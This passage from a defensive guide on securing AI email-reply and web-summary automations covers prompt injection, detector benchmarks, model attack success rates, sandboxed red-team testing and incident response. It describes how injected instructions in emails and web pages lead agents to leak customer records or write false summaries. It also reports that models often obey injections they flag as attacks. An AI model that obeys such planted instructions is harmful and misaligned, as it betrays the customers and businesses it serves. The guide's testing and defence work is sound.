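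### Injection checks before the model, sensitive-data checks after it

An injection check has to run before the model reads the text, because an agent step may already have called its tools by the time a later check runs. Zapier's setup instructions can mislead builders because they put the guardrail after the AI step. That order suits the personal-data check, but a list of uses further down the same page recommends checking outside input for injection before it reaches the model.

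A guardrail first checks each new email for prompt injection. If it detects an injection or returns no result, the email goes to a colleague. Otherwise, a model step writes a reply, and a filter or another guardrail checks that reply for other people's data and unknown links.

yes, or no result → colleague
          → send
```

The check should scan everything that goes into the prompt, in the form the model will read, including any text the flow extracts from attachments. A check that runs before an agent step doesn't cover what the agent's tools return later, and neither does a label around the incoming email.

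Zapier also lets builders attach its guardrails to an agent as a tool, which the agent uses when its instructions call for it. The check then depends on the model it is supposed to protect, whereas a separate step in front of the agent runs every time.

Checks for sensitive data belong after the model, where they can catch it before it is sent. In example A, a general check for personal data is nearly useless there because almost every good reply contains a customer's name or address. The same check before the model would flag nearly every incoming email, although companies that want to keep personal data away from a model provider may still use it there. Narrower rules work better on replies. An ordinary filter can hold back any reply that contains an email address other than the customer's own, or more than one order number. n8n's URL check can flag every link except those to domains the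 builder lists, and its secret-key check looks for passwords and access tokens.

There is good evidence for checking the output with ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attempts by an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in application code that checked each response before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The tests used embedded secrets, which are probably easier for code to recognise than one customer's details in a reply to another, so a similar filter in a support flow may miss some leaks.

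### How detectors perform on fixed test sets

A detector's score on one set of attacks is a poor predictor of its score on another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen small, downloadable detectors on three test sets. Two of the sets, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents, and τ-bench's agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model, which guaranteed that every result was harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again. The third set, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and programming answers.

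The three middle columns show the share of attacks each detector caught when Liu set it to flag 1% of harmless text. The last column shows how much harmless text each detector flagged at its default setting.

| Detector | AgentDojo (office, travel, banking) | τ-bench (customer service) | BIPIA (emails, tables, code) | False alarms on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
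| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

Liu traces the differences to training. Detectors work on text that resembles their training data, and PIGuard's developers had trained it on more than 1,000 BIPIA examples. On other material it can make obvious errors, such as giving its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. Liu's attacks did not adapt to the detectors, so the catch rates are upper limits for an attacker who does.

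Security vocabulary causes many false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), three detectors that scored above 0.96 out of 1 on familiar data still flagged a substantial share of harmless texts about security. This matters for a support inbox, where people write every day about locked accounts and lost passwords, or ask the company to disregard an earlier message.

For web pages, the best source is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), because most of its injections came from live websites. The researchers, from the search company Perplexity and Purdue University, collected pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection unchanged, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and made a copy of the same page without the injection. This way, a detector can't score well just by noticing that attacked pages cover different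 subjects.

The next table uses the pages in Markdown, a simplified text format that scrapers often return. The catch rates are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm figures that Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector | Injected pages caught | Clean pages flagged | False alarms per morning in example B (50 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 15.1% | about 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 21.0% | about 10 |
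| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 3.8% | about 2 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 94% | 7.4% | about 4 |

The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, their own small detector, on other pages from the same collection, so Liu's warning applies to it. The results for the three general models are a better guide for n8n, where the builder chooses the model behind the check, although n8n uses a different prompt. Neither study tested Zapier's guardrail, and Zapier's help page gives no catch rate for it.

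For some kinds of injection, the models' detection rates were 14 to 16 percentage points lower when they read the page as Markdown than when they read its HTML source. This is another reason to scan the text in the form the model will receive.

Chen and colleagues also found that models often follow injections they can recognize. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injected instruction, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked to classify it. So a separate check isn't redundant, even if it uses the same model as the step it protects.

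### How often current models obey injected instructions

Developers publish figures on their models' resistance to prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Several use a collection of attacks from the security company Gray Swan and report the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives OpenAI's.

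| Model | Published by | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not quoted | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not quoted | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, presumably because the two companies used different attacks or settings. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is exactly four times as resistant as GPT-6 Astra. Each company's own figures do show clear progress.

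Results also depend heavily on the model's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen. Neither test covers an inbox flow, so a builder can't look up the success rate for attacks on one.

Testing with only fixed attacks understates the risk from someone who keeps trying and learns from each failure. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on 1,024 tasks. They first ran each injection as they found it on the web, then let an automated attacker revise and retry it, for up to 64 attempts in all.

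| Model under attack | Original injection | After revision | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to make the agent change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The two right-hand columns roughly match the two examples. In example B, the attacker wants a false summary, and all four models were easier to push into a false answer than into a harmful action. In example A, an attacker usually wants the agent to look something up and send it.

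After each failure, the automated attacker could examine the agent's whole run, whereas a stranger who emails example A sees only the reply, if there is one. The researchers didn't use this attacker against GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which are probably harder targets. OpenAI's own automated attacker failed in 96.23% of its queries against GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.79% against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used similar attackers to train that model, though, so an unfamiliar one might do better.

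Published defences have fared badly against attackers who adapt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. In one, adaptive attacks got past all eight defences more than half the time, and in the other they beat twelve defences more than 90% of the time. The paper adds that these results apply where the attacker can probe the model or the detector closely.

The closest match to example A is LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which contestants tried to make an email assistant send a message of their choosing. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) counted a submission as fully successful only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence failed to detect it, and the assistant called the right tool with the right recipient and content. That happened in 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second.

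### False alarms in example A

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary emails, which makes even a good detector's alarms mostly false. Suppose that one in 4,000 emails to the support inbox is hostile, and that the guardrail catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. At 400 emails a day, 4,000 emails take ten days to arrive:

hostile emails caught: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms: 3,999 × 0.01 ≈ 40

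A colleague who opens the flagged emails will find about one real attack for every 44 false alarms. This ratio depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate.

| Harmless emails flagged | False alarms in ten days | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 18% |
| 1% | 40 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 15% | 600 | 0.15% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the colleague has a manageable four flagged emails a day to read. At 15%, about the rate at which GPT-6 Astra flagged clean web pages, there would be 60 a day, and the company might as well have left those emails to staff. Deleting flagged emails automatically would be worse than either, since even at 1%, 40 customers would go unanswered every ten days to stop an average of 0.9 attacks.

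A guardrail is more useful for noticing a determined attacker than for stopping one. If someone sends 30 hostile emails in a day and the guardrail has a 90% chance of catching each, it will flag about 27, compared with the usual four flagged emails a day. But there is also a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 gets past. An alert for any day with ten or more flagged emails is worth adding. With an average of four a day, chance alone would trigger it on fewer than one day in 100.

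The builder can measure the false-alarm rate before the guardrail goes live, for example by running the check over a past day's 400 emails and writing the results to a sheet, with no other steps attached. If it flags four harmless emails, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.5%. Zapier recommends testing on a company's own data for the same reason Liu does.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can write again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, independent of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

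1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost certain |

In example A, 100 emails are a quarter of one day's traffic, and an attacker who spread them over a month would add about three a day. In example B, the flow reads each page once every morning, so 100 attempts would take more than three months.

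Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the formula can give too high a figure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack on that older model worked 4.7% of the time. The formula would predict a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%, probably because some of the test situations resisted nearly every attempt while others gave way quickly. If an attacker learns from failures, the formula can instead give too low a figure, because later attempts are more likely to work than the first.

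For a builder, the table is mostly a reason to adopt the earlier redesign, in which an attack that succeeds on the 700th email still exposes only the sender's own record.

### Testing a copy of the flow

The builder can test how the flow behaves under attack on a copy that can't reach real customers. Chen and colleagues provide a good model. They put each agent in a closed environment with invented private data, defined success before the run, and checked for it in the agent's answer and in changes to the environment. They restored the environment to its starting state before every attempt.

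For example A, the same approach looks like this:

1. **Copy the flow and replace every connection.** The copy gets its own test mailbox, a test customer database and a private chat channel. Someone then opens each step, including any workflow that a tool calls, and confirms that no live account remains.
2. **Fill the database with marked fakes.** Twenty invented customers are enough. Each record contains its own made-up code word, so that a word turning up in an outgoing message shows which record leaked.
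3. **Set up the outsider's mailbox.** This is an ordinary account at a free provider that the tester controls. It belongs to one of the invented customers, and a second such account plays a third party.
4. **Put a harmless instruction in each entry point.** The instruction asks for something the flow would never do by itself, such as adding a particular made-up word to the reply, or sending a fake record to the third-party mailbox. Subject, display name, body, quoted thread, attachment and the notes in a customer record each get their own run, so the result shows which path worked.
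5. **Record what happened.** For every run, the tester notes the guardrail's result, every tool call with its inputs, and every message or web request that left the flow. The evidence comes from the receiving mailbox and the run history. The model's own account of what it did isn't evidence.
6. **Reset the copy.** Text from one run can stay in a customer note and influence the next, so the tester restores the records each time.

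A run fails if the made-up word appears in the reply, a message reaches anyone except the sender, another customer's code word appears anywhere outside the database, or the agent calls a tool that the email gave it no reason to call. The first kind of failure shows only that a stranger can influence what the reply says. That may be tolerable for a draft in the rebuilt flow, but it would be a reason to stop sending free-text replies automatically.

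In example B, the tester adds a company-owned web page to the copy's list and puts test text in the main article, a comment, a hidden paragraph and the page's description. The tester then checks the sheet and the chat channel for the made-up word, and checks whether the summaries of the other pages changed.

A second kind of test replaces the model step with an ordinary step that always returns a bad answer, such as a category that isn't on the list, a price of 9,999,999 or a reply containing three other customers' code words. The filters and the approval step should stop every one of these. The test gives the same result each time, so one run per bad answer is usually enough, and it remains useful against a stronger attacker or with a different model. A builder with time for only one kind of test should choose this one.

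The tester should also send the copy about 20 ordinary customer questions and check that they still get sensible answers, because a flow that sends every email to a colleague would pass all the tests above. If the flow pauses for a person's approval, the tester should run the four approval checks from the previous section in the same session.

### What a clean result can show

If a tester runs the harmless instructions 100 times and the model never obeys, the true rate of obeying could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance that the model never obeys in 100 runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. As a rule of thumb, if the model never obeys in *n* runs, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*.

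| Runs without a success | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an attack has a true success rate of 3%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean result on 100 test runs is therefore compatible with an attack that almost always works eventually. Spreading the runs over five entry points weakens the evidence further, because each gets only 20.

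The same caution applies to the developers' figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. That is impressive, but if each scenario counts as one try, the true attack success rate could still be about 2.3%.

The limit of 3/*n* also covers only instructions like the ones in the test. A colleague's polite request for a made-up word is much weaker than an instruction an attacker has spent weeks on. Companies with a lot to lose can hire specialists to attack the copy. A small business is better off spending its time on the tests that replace the model, because they show what happens if the model obeys.

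### When to repeat the tests

The tests describe the flow as it was on the day. The builder should run them again after changing any of these:

- the model, including when the provider replaces the version behind the same name;
- the prompt, a mapping, or the wording or threshold of a guardrail;
- a tool, a connection, or a workflow that a tool calls;
- the places that feed the flow, such as a new form that writes to the customer database.

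A short test every three months catches unreported changes, including platform updates. Zapier also advises builders to review their guardrails periodically and try them against new kinds of input. A model upgrade usually improves resistance to prompt injection, but it can also change how the model fills in a field or words a category, which may cause an exact-match filter to start sending every email to a colleague.

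Keeping the copy of the flow and its fake records makes the tests easy to repeat. The tests that replace the model take perhaps half an hour, and those that use harmless instructions can run overnight.

### Run logs

A successful attack on example A would look like a normal run, so the company needs records that show what was unusual about it. For each run, these are worth keeping:

- the time, the run's ID, and the sender's address with the results of the email authentication checks;
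- the name of the model and the guardrail's result;
- each tool call, with the search term and the IDs of the records that came back;
- the recipient and subject of every outgoing message, and the address of every web request;
- who approved or declined, and when.

If a customer complains about a strange email after three months, the platform may no longer have a record of the run that sent it. Zapier stores the data that its guardrails process, including personal data, for 7 days in its logs and for 29 to 69 days in the run history. Zapier's announcement of the feature says that it retains no data, but the longer help page is safer to plan around. To keep a record for longer, a last step in the flow can copy the fields above to a separate table that only one or two people can open.

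That table should hold record IDs, not the records themselves, or it becomes another store of private data to protect. It also contains outside text, which matters if someone later asks a model to summarise the table.

Ordinary filters can monitor the table. In the original example A, a normal run has one lookup and at most one reply, so an alert on three or more lookups, or on a recipient who isn't in the customer database, would catch most bulk theft on the day it happened. Rejected emails are also worth reviewing, because twenty flagged messages from new addresses in a week may be the only sign that somebody is practising an attack.

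### What to do first after a suspected leak

The person who notices a problem should switch off the flow before investigating. That closes all its write paths at once, so an attacker can't keep using them by sending more emails during the investigation. Runs waiting for approval or a delay may still resume afterwards, so someone should cancel those too. The builder shouldn't delete the flow, because that may also delete its history.

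Next, the company revokes the keys behind its connections, starting with the one that would do the most harm in a stranger's hands. In example A that is usually the customer database, but the mailbox goes first if people use its address to log in to other services, since whoever can read it can reset those passwords. The company has to revoke each key at the service that issued it, because removing a connection from Zapier, n8n or Make deletes only the platform's copy. A key that somebody has already copied keeps working until the issuing service cancels it. If the company suspects a malicious community node or a flaw in an n8n server, it needs to replace every credential on that server.

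Then someone exports the run history before it expires and works out what data went out. The log table lists the records each run returned, and the sent folder contains the emails. Data sent in a web request won't appear in the sent folder, so the addresses of those requests matter as much as the emails.

Someone also has to remove any copies of the injected text from customer notes, calendars and shared sheets, or the same attack may start again when the flow is switched back on. Companies that handle personal data in the EU or UK generally have 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so the person responsible for data protection should hear about it on the first day.

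Before turning the flow back on, the builder should reproduce the attack in the test copy, using the original email and the fake records. A new line in the prompt or a more sensitive guardrail may still let the next version of that email through. If the fix removes the lookup, the choice of recipient or the tool that the attacker used, one run of the test that replaces the model will confirm it.
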